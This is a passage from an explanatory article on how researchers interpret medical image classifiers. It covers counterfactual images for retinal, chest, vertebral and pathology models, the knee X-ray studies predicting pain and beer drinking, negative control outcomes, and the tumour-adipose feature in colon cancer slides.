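A thicker ring around the cornea lowered the predicted probability of high HbA1c, even though both the ring and higher HbA1c usually come with age. The panel suspected this was because the screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain tend to be healthier. If so, the classifier has learned a pattern specific to the programme that might not hold in an ordinary clinic.

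Lang and colleagues describe the effect of X-ray exposure inconsistently. According to the abstract and discussion, underexposed X-rays were more likely to be classified as abnormal, but according to the results section, overexposed (darker) ones were. The panel attributes the effect to hospitals often using portable machines for sicker patients, which produce images with more variable exposure. This could account for an effect in either direction, so the direction does not help to test the explanation.

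### Two candidates

The eyelid margin became paler as the predicted probability of high HbA1c rose. The panel thought this might be a subtle sign of disease in the meibomian glands, which line the edge of the eyelid and are more often diseased in people with diabetes. It also listed other possible causes, including medication, irritants, hygiene and make-up. Earlier work gives some independent reason to expect a difference in colour. A 2022 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Parameters and Diseases From Ophthalmic Imaging*, reports that this work predicted HbA1c from photographs of the front of the eye even after shrinking them to 75 × 75 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail but keeps broad differences in colour.

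The other candidate concerns sex. The more visible the choroidal vessels were, the more likely the classifier was to predict a man. Lang and colleagues note that earlier research on the choroid had suggested the opposite. The panel wondered whether men and women in UK Biobank differed in short-sightedness or retinal pigment, either of which would affect how visible the vessels are. In the discussion section, though, the researchers describe more pigment in eyes classified as female and say this adds to the evidence for sex differences in the choroid, but the result cannot simply be added to earlier measurements that it contradicts.

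### How the panel reasoned about race

On chest X-rays, the bones became more visible as the predicted probability that the patient was Black rose. Denser bones show up more clearly on an X-ray, and average bone density differs between racial groups. The panel left the cause open rather than report a biological explanation, because race is a social category and bone density also depends on nutrition and environment, which the dataset did not record.

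Gichoya's group had found that networks still predicted race almost as well after the brightest parts of the X-rays were clipped. The two results are compatible, because a classifier may respond to visible bones but still predict race without them. A counterfactual image can therefore show that a feature affects the prediction, but not that the feature is necessary for it.

The panel classed the other two attributes, lung volume and the collarbones, as probable confounders. A larger upper lung made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some studies report that this disease is less common in Black people, while others report that doctors screen them for it less often.

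Experts can usually think of a reason for a pattern, so their explanations need to be checked against the data, as the example of the collarbones shows. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken at the bedside, and Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often, so the panel expected high collarbones to raise the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Instead, high collarbones lowered it. A second explanation, based on curvature of the spine, also predicted the wrong direction. Lang and Cole-Lewis report that the team verified that White patients in this dataset were relatively more common among the bedside X-rays than among the standard ones, which fits the classifier's behaviour.

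The experts could also see some attributes changing that they could not describe or explain. These may be the most interesting for discovery, but nobody can measure them without the model until someone can describe them.

### What a generator can add or leave out

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, a paper from September 2026, points out that a generated image may reflect the classifier, the generator's model of a plausible image, or an accident of the search procedure, and that it is hard to tell which. It proposes working without a generator. That removes one source of error, but the generator also keeps the changes realistic, so the results may be harder for a doctor to read.

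Generated images can exaggerate the real difference between groups of patients. In *Counterfactual Image Synthesis for Discovery of Personalized Predictive Image Markers*, Kumar, Hu and colleagues (2022) took brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis whose disease was active a year later and generated versions that a classifier would assign to patients without such activity. The generated scans had fewer lesions, as expected, since a high lesion volume is a known predictor of activity. But their average lesion volume was 2.27, compared with 13.40 in real patients whose disease became active and 7.20 in those whose disease stayed inactive, so the generator removed far more than the real difference between the groups. The images also changed in places without visible lesions, and Kumar and colleagues offer these changes as candidate markers for future study. They examined them only by eye,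 in individual patients, and there is no way to tell from the images whether these changes are exaggerated too.

A generator may also use the same number to control two features that usually occur together in the training images. Increasing that number changes the prediction, but either feature could be responsible. StylEx reduces this problem by searching for separate attributes, but it cannot guarantee that each attribute is a single feature. For instance, generated photographs with added eyeliner might also show slightly different skin or lashes. Researchers could test whether eyeliner alone changes the prediction by adding only eyeliner to real photographs, much as DeGrave's group moved the tokens between X-rays.

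A counterfactual image can only show features that the generator can draw. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) tested an encoder for StyleGAN2, the kind of generator on which StylEx is based, on CT images of broken vertebrae. The reconstructed vertebrae looked much like the originals, but they had mostly lost the cavity left by the fracture, which is the most important feature of a broken vertebra. StylEx is meant to prevent such losses by also requiring, during training, that the classifier respond to the reconstruction as it did to the original.

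### A lung next to the spine

Most newer work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in small steps and can then produce a new image from pure noise. Atad and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder, which also stores the main content of each image in an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. It preserved the fractures in the vertebrae much better than StyleGAN2 did.

They trained it on 12,019 images of vertebrae without using any labels. Then they fitted a simple linear classifier that separates broken from healthy vertebrae in the space of embeddings. The boundary between the two classes is a flat surface, and $n$ is the direction at right angles to it. To turn a broken vertebra into a healthy one, they moved its embedding $w$ through the boundary to the mirror position on the other side, where $d(w)$ is its signed distance from the boundary:

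$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 2\,d(w)\,\frac{n}{\lVert n \rVert}$$

This worked for many images, and the collapsed vertebra regained its height. But when Atad and colleagues moved the embedding further in the healthy direction, a piece of lung appeared beside the spine. Fractures in their data were more frequent in the lower back, so making the vertebra "healthier" also in effect moved it up the spine, to where the lungs are. A doctor would recognise the lung as a mistake, but a similar error that produced an unfamiliar texture in the retina could pass for a discovery.

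Atad and colleagues call the lung a hallucination in one place and a bias of the model in another, but these are different faults. If the classifier treats signs of the upper spine as evidence of health, the image has exposed a real shortcut. Otherwise, the lung is only a by-product of how the embedding stores images. Comparing the classifier's scores for healthy vertebrae from the upper and lower spine would help to show which is the case. In another example, the vertebra next to the target changed while the target stayed the same. A clinician who reviewed other images found added blurring and swelling around brain tumours that had only partly disappeared.

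### Realistic images are not necessarily faithful

Diffusion models can produce images that experts cannot tell from real ones. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) used one to add signs of diabetic retinopathy to images of healthy retinas and remove them from images of diseased ones. Ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three. They were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Ophthalmologists spotted about 90% of the images generated by an older method that used no diffusion model.

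In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded retinopathy about as accurately in generated photographs (78%) as in real ones (81%). There were only 20 generated images, all chosen for their realism, so this result probably shows the method at its best.

The researchers chose a setting that controls how far the generated image may depart from the original. A strict setting left traces of the lesions, while a loose one removed them but also changed the blood vessels. Doctors know what diabetic retinopathy looks like, so they would discount the change in the vessels. With an unfamiliar prediction such as sex, they could not tell the real difference from the side effect, and any apparent discovery would depend on the chosen setting.

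Fang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Decision Reasoning*, describe their diffusion method as a tool for knowledge discovery. They used lung CT scans from 566 COVID-19 inpatients at one hospital to predict who would die within ten days, with an AUC of 0.79. When they strengthened the features that raised the predicted risk, the generated images showed more cloudy areas, more vessels and less lung area. Other studies had already linked these features to the course of the disease, and Fang and colleagues take the match as support for their method. The study successfully checks the method against known signs but has not yet produced new knowledge.

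### Cancer slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, stained pink and purple and viewed under a microscope. Counterfactual images are appealing because the relevant pattern may extend over the whole slide, in which case a heat map would highlight everything without explaining the prediction. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles.

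Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) present a method called MoPaDi in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. Their main example is microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA that is used as a biomarker in colorectal cancer. Their classifier was only moderately good, with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on frozen tissue from other patients. When they edited tiles towards instability, the glands lost their structure, the tumour grew in solid sheets, and mucus and immune cells increased. Three pathologists recognised the changes in tissue structure, and all of these signs were already in the literature.

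Many tiles also changed colour, which could mean that the classifier was relying on how each hospital stains its slides. To check this, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair of tiles, one with the original tissue and the new stain, and one with the new tissue and the original stain. If $f$ is the classifier's score, the contribution of the tissue is the average of its effect under each stain:

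$$\varphi_{\text{tissue}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(f(\text{new tissue, old stain}) - f(\text{original})\big) + \big(f(\text{counterfactual}) - f(\text{old tissue, new stain})\big)\Big]$$

The score rose by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from the tissue and 1.1 from the stain (medians need not add up exactly). The classifier therefore responded mainly to tissue structure, although the software that swaps stains does not separate tissue from stain perfectly.

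The researchers also tested the generated tiles on three other classifiers, built on different image models, and the predictions of all three moved in the intended direction. The changes are therefore unlikely to be specific to one network. But all of these classifiers were trained on data from the same patients, so they could rely on the same shortcuts.

In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to whole slides in November. They began with 141 million tiles from 32 groups of cancer patients and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding into many simpler components, to find recurring patterns such as gland formation. They then edited the tiles that most influenced a classifier's prediction. In normal colon tissue, changing about 6% of the tiles raised the predicted probability of a tumour to nearly 1. Two pathologists from a group of six assessed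 each of 30 cases, and in 58 of the 60 assessments they judged the edited image closer to the intended diagnosis than the original.

Qin and colleagues first tried changing one component at a time, as StylEx does, but this often produced visible artefacts or unintended changes. They got better images by steering each tile towards a complete example of the target pattern. However, this changes many features together, so a shift in the prediction no longer shows which feature was responsible. The pathologists' approval of the images does not show this either, because a generated tumour can look convincing whichever of its features the classifier uses.

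*CPathOGen* (2026) uses generated slides to test existing pathology models, with more control over the position and form of the tissue. This suits questions about features that researchers have already identified, but it is less likely to reveal new ones. Experts still need to review the images, whatever the method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that edits can introduce unrealistic textures or violate biological constraints, such as those on the shape of cell nuclei.

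### From generated images to real measurements

A counterfactual image can show what a model responds to, but it is not evidence that real patients differ in the same way. A generated eye belongs to no patient whose blood sugar could be measured, so measuring its eyelid only describes the generator and the classifier. Lang and colleagues accordingly present their candidates as hypotheses, and Qin and colleagues say that any markers found with their method would need clinical and biological validation.

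Real measurements support some candidates. Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured the colour around the fovea, although only within one dataset. For the link between the choroid and sex, Yamashita's group measured real photographs and found the area around the disc redder in men, in work done both before and after StylEx. This is consistent with more visible choroidal vessels, but redness could have other causes, and the measurements did not start from the StylEx result.

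The pale eyelid margin would be simple to test. Researchers could measure the colour of the margin in new photographs, without the classifier, and compare people with high and normal HbA1c, matched for age, sex and skin tone and wearing no make-up. The patients should come from a clinic that does not refer its sickest patients elsewhere. If the difference appeared again, examining the meibomian glands in the same people could show whether the panel's explanation was right.

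## Knee X-rays: predicting pain, beer drinking and diet

Researchers can look for a pale eyelid margin in new patients because they know what to measure. But one team has argued for a medical finding from knee X-rays although it could not name the image feature behind it. Another team later used the same collection of X-rays to predict whether people drink beer. The collection comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed 4,796 people who had or were at risk of knee osteoarthritis, a breakdown of the joint's cartilage and bone. Both teams used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network.

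### Pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors rate osteoarthritis on an X-ray with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (no signs) to 4 (severe). It predicts pain poorly, since some people with a grade of 0 are in severe pain and some with a grade of 4 have none. Black patients in the United States also report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Stress and other causes outside the knee could explain this, but the grade might also not reflect damage inside the knee that is more common in Black patients. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* notes that the grade comes from an all-white group of patients in the 1950s.

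In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They trained a network to predict patients' own pain reports, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. They reasoned that if an X-ray predicts the extra pain, much of the cause is probably in the knee. Patients reported their pain in a questionnaire, which was scored from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain). The team trained and tuned the network on 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others, with up to five yearly visits per person.

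In the test group, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than the other patients, 97% of whom were white. The table shows how much of this gap, and of two others, remained when Pierson's team compared patients with the same grade or the same predicted pain. The percentages are the share of each gap that disappeared.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Same grade | Same predicted pain |
|---|---|---|---|
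| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9%) | 6.1 (43%) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain between individual knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Both figures are low, but a measure that predicts individual pain poorly can still account for much of the difference in pain between two groups. About a fifth of the observations also had a radiologist's MRI scores. Among these, the network's predictions accounted for 52% of the racial gap in pain, and the MRI scores for only 2%.

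*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as its example of an algorithm built to remedy a health disparity. Pierson's team simulated one such use, in which surgeons consider knee replacement for patients with severe pain and severe damage. In the simulation, judging damage by the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The team calls this analysis speculative because the data did not show how surgeons decide.

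More than half of the racial gap remained. Commenting on the study, the UNC School of Medicine stresses that psychological and social factors, such as stress from racism, can also contribute to pain.

### Could the network be recognising race?

A network could also get the 43% by recognising race and predicting more pain for Black patients, because Black patients in the training data reported more. Yi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race*, trained networks on X-rays from the same collection to tell white from non-white patients, and the AUC was 0.98.

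Pierson's team measured the remaining gap, $b$, with a linear regression. It can be written as

$$b = \Delta_{\text{reported}} - c\,\Delta_{\text{predicted}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and $c$ is how much reported pain rises with each point of predicted pain among patients of the same group. The network accounted for 10.6 − 6.1 = 4.5 points, which is the value of the last term.

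Suppose a network recognises race and adds 3 points to the predicted pain of every Black patient. The differences between patients within each group stay the same, so $c$ does not change. If $c$ is 0.9, the remaining gap shrinks by 2.7 points, even though the network has found no additional damage in anyone's knee.

Pierson's team checked whether the network was only recognising race. Its predictions were more accurate than the grade within each racial group, and they still predicted pain after the team adjusted for race, income and education. $c$ is therefore well above zero, and the network must detect something besides race. The checks do not measure how much of the difference in predicted pain between the groups comes from race itself.

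In a more informative experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn to add pain for them. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap (present author's calculation). Networks trained on the same number of patients, but with a more diverse mix, accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team concludes that a diverse training set helps a network learn features that matter in Black patients' knees. That may be right, but a network that used race as a shortcut would produce the same pattern. Such a shortcut probably doesn't explain the fifth or so of the gap that the network accounted for without training on Black patients, but it could explain the rest of the 43%.

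### A map of the joint, but no named feature

Pierson's team looked for the signal with occlusion maps, made by placing a soft-edged grey circle at each of 1,024 positions on the X-ray. In the published example, the map highlighted the space between the thighbone and shinbone and the area around it. A second method also gave some weight to the other knee, which was visible in the same image.

This makes a marker at the edge of the film an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the network had found damage. Yi's group also made heat maps, which highlighted the top of the shinbone for predictions of sex and the inner end of the thighbone for predictions of race. Those bones form the same joint, so the location does not show whether a network detected damage or race.

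Pierson's team also compared the predictions with 19 features that radiologists already score, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Together, the 19 features explained 73% of the variation in predicted pain. Adjusting for them did not weaken the link between predicted and reported pain, so the network was not merely weighting known features differently. The team says it could not determine which features the network used.

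### Beer and refried beans

Participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative also answered questions about their diet. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained networks on more than 25,000 of the Initiative's knee X-rays to predict who avoided beer and who avoided refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the team insists that the models found no "hidden truth about beans or beer" in the knee, but that the results were not due to chance.

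The Dartmouth team looked for ways a network could reach such an answer, and one is to recognise the hospital. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, could predict with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken an X-ray, and they found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed significantly between centres. If people in one city drink more beer, a network that recognises the city's equipment can use it to help predict beer drinking. A network could use the manufacturer of the X-ray machine in the same way. The networks could also learn to predict the year in which an X-ray was taken.

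Demographics offer another route. ZME Science reports that the team's networks identified patients' sex with 98.7% accuracy and their race with 92.1%. To see how far sex alone could go, suppose that 70% of beer drinkers and 35% of abstainers are men (invented numbers). For a yes-or-no clue like this one, the AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.70 - 0.35}{2} = 0.675$$

Such a network would be using real anatomical differences between men and women, but it would have learned nothing about beer. External validation might not reveal this problem, because men may drink more beer than women at other hospitals too.

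The Dartmouth team did not establish which information the network used to predict beer drinking. Health Imaging quotes the team's warning that a network's ability to learn a variable "merely establishes potential" and does not prove that the network uses it for another task. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* goes beyond this evidence in stating that the software did use race, gender and location. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes attempts to block individual shortcuts as only marginally successful, because the networks picked up other patterns instead.

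The bean predictions also came with heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls spurious. If the label had been a disease, someone might well have found a medical reason for the marked areas.

The beer result also weakens the team's earlier work. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) predicted pain from the same collection and explained 14% of its variation. The team argued that this percentage sets a lower bound on how much of the pain the knee's structure can explain. That follows only if the network got its information from the knee's condition. If some of the 14% comes from the patient's sex, race or hospital, the share explained by the knee's structure could be lower.

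Their figures also allow a rough comparison of how well pain and beer drinking can be predicted. For pain scores below 90, the 2023 network flagged 62% of the painful knees and 39% of the others. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66 if the network's scores follow bell curves (present author's calculation). The AUC for beer drinking was 0.73. The pain network exceeded this only for extreme pain, with scores below 40, where its AUC was 0.78. The strength of a prediction therefore does not show which of the two results is medically meaningful.

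### Negative control outcomes

Epidemiologists would call beer drinking a negative control outcome, meaning one that the suspected cause cannot affect but that shares its confounders. Suppose people who had a flu vaccine die less often in winter. If they also break fewer bones, which no flu vaccine prevents, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with, and that may explain some of the difference in deaths.

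To apply this to an image model, researchers keep the images, the network and the training procedure, but replace the label with a control label that the image cannot plausibly show, such as beer drinking. An AUC clearly above 0.5 on new patients then indicates how well a network can predict from confounders alone. Next, they make the same adjustments for the control label as for the real one. If matching patients for site, sex, race and body mass lowers the AUC for beer to 0.5, the same matching probably removes much of the confounding from the pain result. If the AUC stays at 0.65, some confounding remains and may affect the pain result too.

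Training on shuffled labels, as Delavari's group did with retinal photographs, is a weaker test. Shuffling breaks the label's link to the disease, but also to the hospital, the patient's sex and everything else, so it can't reveal a confounder. It can reveal a fault in the procedure, such as the same patients appearing in both training and test data.

A negative control is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real label. Beer drinking may depend more on sex than knee pain does. If so, its AUC overstates the problem for pain, and simply subtracting it from the AUC for pain would not be valid. A better test would use several control labels that vary with site, race, sex and body mass about as much as pain does.

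### Why plausibility is not enough

Most people would accept the pain result but reject the beer result, because drinking has no obvious connection to the knee. But an expert could probably explain the beer result too. Heavy drinking is associated with lower bone density, and beer can add weight, which strains the joint. A strict plausibility test would also reject real discoveries, just as judging heat maps by known anatomy does.

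Evidence from outside the network shows that the state of the knee joint is one cause of pain, because replacing a damaged joint usually relieves the pain. There is no comparable evidence from knee surgery that the state of the joint affects beer drinking.

Pierson's team also tested the result in several ways that a shortcut might have failed:

- They retrained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, for each site in turn. On average it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The drop from 43% could come from the loss of site clues or from the smaller training set.
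- They adjusted for site, age, sex, body mass, smoking, drinking and several other factors. Reported pain had risen by 0.94 points for each point of predicted pain, and after the adjustment it still rose by 0.77.
- They divided patients into four groups by body mass. In each one the network predicted pain better than the grade did.
- They followed patients over time. Among people who started with the same pain, those with worse predictions (by one standard deviation) had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later. The predictions also anticipated a worsening of the grade itself, though only slightly.

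Adjustment removes only the factors that researchers recorded, and only as precisely as they recorded them. It can also remove too much. Extra weight damages knees, so adjusting for body mass may hide some of the damage that the network correctly detected. Beer drinking also remained partly predictable after researchers removed obvious clues, so a signal that survives one adjustment proves little. The link with later worsening on the X-ray is more persuasive because it concerns the disease itself. Together, the tests make it likely that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade misses. They support the 43% figure much less well. Putting a negative control through the same adjustments would help to show how much of that figure to believe.

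### Tests on other patients

Pierson's team asked for validation in independent populations, and a suitable dataset now exists. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 503,261 knee X-rays of 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, from four hospitals. Black patients reported an average knee pain of 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and white patients 3.6.

*Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction* (Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues at Emory, 2025) predicted pain for 17,157 of these patients. The predictions were off by slightly more than 2 points on average, with similar errors across racial groups. The paper does not report the error from always guessing the average pain score, so it is hard to tell how much the X-rays contributed. It also does not test whether the predictions account for the racial gap. The 2023 Dartmouth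 study is not a replication in other patients either, because it used the same participants as Pierson's team.

In a small external test on 150 X-rays from two other centres, the AUC of Yi's network fell from 0.98 to 0.79 for race, but only from 0.99 to 0.91 for sex. Part of the race signal may therefore be specific to the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Yi and colleagues still present their heat maps as evidence of distinct bone biomarkers for race and sex, although they did not measure any bones.

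### Teaching readers with occlusion maps

People might learn to recognise a feature that nobody can name. In *From AI to Eye*, Faghani, Tiegs-Heiden and colleagues tested this at the Mayo Clinic with a network that identified sex from knee X-rays with 96% accuracy. Six readers at first identified sex correctly 62% of the time on average. They then studied X-rays labelled with the patient's sex, and three of them also received occlusion maps. Two weeks later, all six judged 50 new X-rays and averaged 77%.

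The group with maps reached 80% and the group without them 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Only the group with maps improved significantly over the starting level, but this does not show that the maps helped, because the difference between the two groups' final scores could still be due to chance. Each group made only 150 judgements. Reliably detecting a true difference of six percentage points would take about 770 per group, even if every judgement were independent (present author's calculation).

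The Mayo study included a comparison group of readers who got only the correct labels. The Vancouver study, in which ophthalmologists learned to tell men's retinas from women's, had no such group. The Mayo readers who got only labels did nearly as well as those who also got an explanation. Faghani and colleagues suggest that knowing the task was possible motivated people to learn it. The readers improved, but the paper does not report which features they looked for.

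Two radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital had less success with X-rays of the hand. *Beyond Human Perception* (Yune, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that identified sex correctly in 95.9% of cases. The radiologists studied 70 and 120 labelled X-rays with heat maps, and found no pattern that distinguished the sexes. When they repeated a 50-image test, one scored 58% both times and the other fell from 46% to 42%. Half the patients in the hand collection were 12 or younger, and most of the difference in bone size between the sexes develops during puberty. The Mayo readers may have succeeded because they could learn to judge size. This would be easy to check by rescaling all the knee X-rays to the same width and testing the readers again.

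## Colon cancer slides: tumour cells next to fat

The readers at the Mayo Clinic got better at telling men's knees from women's, but nobody recorded which feature they had learned to use. A team from Google and the Medical University of Graz in Austria got further in colon cancer, using a network that predicts survival to identify a feature that pathologists can describe, find under a microscope and score.

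Researchers had claimed discoveries from tumour slides before. In 2011, Beck and colleagues reported that features of the stroma, the supporting tissue around tumour cells, were associated with survival in breast cancer. Their software measured features that people had defined in advance, so there was no network to explain. In 2019, Courtiol and colleagues trained a network to predict survival directly from slides of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Researchers typically study heat maps or the parts of slides with the most extreme scores to find out what such a network responds to. These can suggest a feature, but they don't show how much of the network's output the feature accounts for.

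### A network trained on survival times

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, studied patients with stage II or III disease. In stage II the tumour has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, and in stage III it has also reached nearby lymph nodes. Chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small share of stage II patients, so doctors want to know which of them are at high risk.

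The team developed the network on 3,652 cases from the Graz archive from 1984 to 2007. They tested it on 1,239 other cases from the same years and on 738 from 2008 to 2013. One network outlined the tumour and a margin around it. A second network then took square patches about half a millimetre wide from this area, turned each into an embedding, averaged the embeddings and computed a single risk score for the patient.

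Nobody told the second network which features to look for. It learned only from how long patients lived before dying of their cancer. Training maximized a quantity called the Cox partial likelihood:

$$\prod_{i\ \text{died}} \frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j:\,T_j \ge T_i} e^{f(X_j)}}$$

Here $f(X_i)$ is the risk score for patient $i$'s slides, and $T_i$ is the time of that patient's death or last follow-up. For each death, the fraction compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation then. Suppose three patients remain, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. If the first one dies next, the fraction is 2.72/4.72, or 0.58. If one of the others dies next, it is 0.21. The network can therefore increase the product by giving high scores to patients who die early.

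The score predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.698 in the older test cases and 0.686 in the newer ones. Adding it to nine features that doctors already record, such as age, tumour grade and lymph node status, raised their combined AUC by 0.055 and 0.038 respectively. The slides therefore contain some information about survival that the standard records lack.

### Sorting the patches into 200 clusters

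Wulczyn and Liu (2023) report in *Learning from deep learning* that common explanation techniques were hard to apply to this network and gave no clear insights. The team instead grouped the patches by appearance and checked which groups were associated with high risk scores.

They used another network, trained to detect whether ordinary photographs look alike, to compute embeddings for 100,000 patches, then grouped these into 200 clusters with a standard procedure called k-means. K-means places 200 centres among the embeddings, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. The team chose 200 because this number best fit the risk scores in a separate set of cases, but the clustering itself used no survival information.

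For each patient they computed the percentage of patches in each cluster, $p_k$, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the network's risk score $f$ from these percentages:

$$\hat f = b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{200} b_k\, p_k, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance in the scores that the regression explains. The features that doctors already record explained 18% in both test sets. The 200 clusters explained 73% in the older cases and 80% in the newer ones, and ten of the clusters alone explained 57% and 61%. Some of the fit with 200 clusters could be due to chance, since 200 random numbers per patient would explain about 27% of the variance among 738 patients (present author's calculation). Wulczyn and colleagues therefore reported a version of $R^2$ that corrects for the number of features.

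Unlike a heat map, this method describes the network's behaviour across all patients and shows how much remains unexplained, which here is about a fifth to a quarter. It suits this network because the network averages its patches, so a patient's score depends on how much of each kind of tissue is present, and the percentages capture most of that. It would probably work less well for a network that responds to how tissues are arranged across the slide.

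But a cluster is a group of patches that look alike, and it may not match a medical concept. Pathologists described one of the ten clusters as out-of-focus regions, mostly with low-grade tumour, meaning tumour that still resembles normal tissue. In the older cases, patients with more of these patches had lower risk scores. The regression cannot show whether the network responded to the tumour or to the blur.

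### The tumour-adipose feature

The cluster most strongly associated with high risk scores showed small groups of tumour cells that looked little like normal tissue and lay next to fat. The team named this pattern the tumour-adipose feature (TAF).

They also ran the network on individual patches. Patches in this cluster had an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Patches in which pathologists had marked tumour cells inside blood or lymph vessels, a known bad sign, averaged 1.03. This is better evidence about the model than the regression, because it shows that the network gives such patches high scores on their own. But each patch contains tumour cells, fat and whatever lies between them, and the team did not edit the patches to find out which of these affected the score.

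They then predicted survival from the percentage of patches that the software counted as TAF, without using the network's score. The table gives the AUC for death from the cancer within five years.

| Patients | Network | TAF alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II, 1984–2007 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Stage II, 2008–2013 | 0.663 | 0.634 |
| Stage III, 1984–2007 | 0.655 | 0.629 |
| Stage III, 2008–2013 | 0.655 | 0.682 |
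| Both stages, 1984–2007 | 0.698 | 0.661 |
| Both stages, 2008–2013 | 0.686 | 0.682 |

A single percentage predicted survival nearly as well as the whole network, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty (the 95% confidence intervals are 0.07 to 0.14 wide). In the retina, the number of vessel branches predicts sex far less well than the best network does. TAF comes much closer to being a named feature that accounts for a network's predictions, although the network itself is only moderately good at predicting survival from slides.

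TAF may only show how deep the tumour has grown, because most of the fat lies outside the muscle of the bowel wall and a tumour usually has to grow through that muscle to reach it. Doctors already record depth as the T category, in which T3 tumours have grown through the muscle but haven't reached the outer surface or another organ. Wulczyn and colleagues repeated the analysis within T3 tumours, and both TAF and the network's score were still significantly associated with survival. Depth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this result doesn't rule it out, because T3 includes tumours that have barely reached the fat as well as tumours that have grown far into it.

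Finally, the team tested whether people could recognise the feature. Two pathologists and three other researchers studied 50 examples, practised on 50 patches with feedback, and then judged 200 new patches, half of them TAF. The pathologists agreed with the clustering software on 87.0% and 90.5% of the new patches, and the other researchers on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. All five belonged to the research team, so outsiders might do less well, but these scores are far above the 66% that people reached on pairs of retinal photographs.

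### From patches to glass slides

Recognising a patch is easier than judging a whole tumour, which can fill many slides. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, March 2023) reported a test on 258 consecutive patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists learned to recognise the feature from the Graz examples, then examined every tumour slide under an ordinary microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They rated TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several) or widespread.

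The two agreed on the exact rating in 72% of cases, and on whether TAF was widespread in 90%. Cohen's kappa for the second comparison was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for pathology. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for tumour cells inside vessels, a feature pathologists routinely report.

The results for survival were more mixed. The main analysis, planned in advance, counted TAF as present if it was multifocal or widespread. Patients with TAF then had a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25), after adjustment for stage. For death from the cancer the hazard ratio was 1.86, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, so the result was not statistically significant. Only 36 of the 123 deaths counted as cancer deaths, too few for a precise estimate. Another planned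 analysis compared each rating with no TAF:

| TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio, any death | Hazard ratio, cancer death |
|---|---|---|---|
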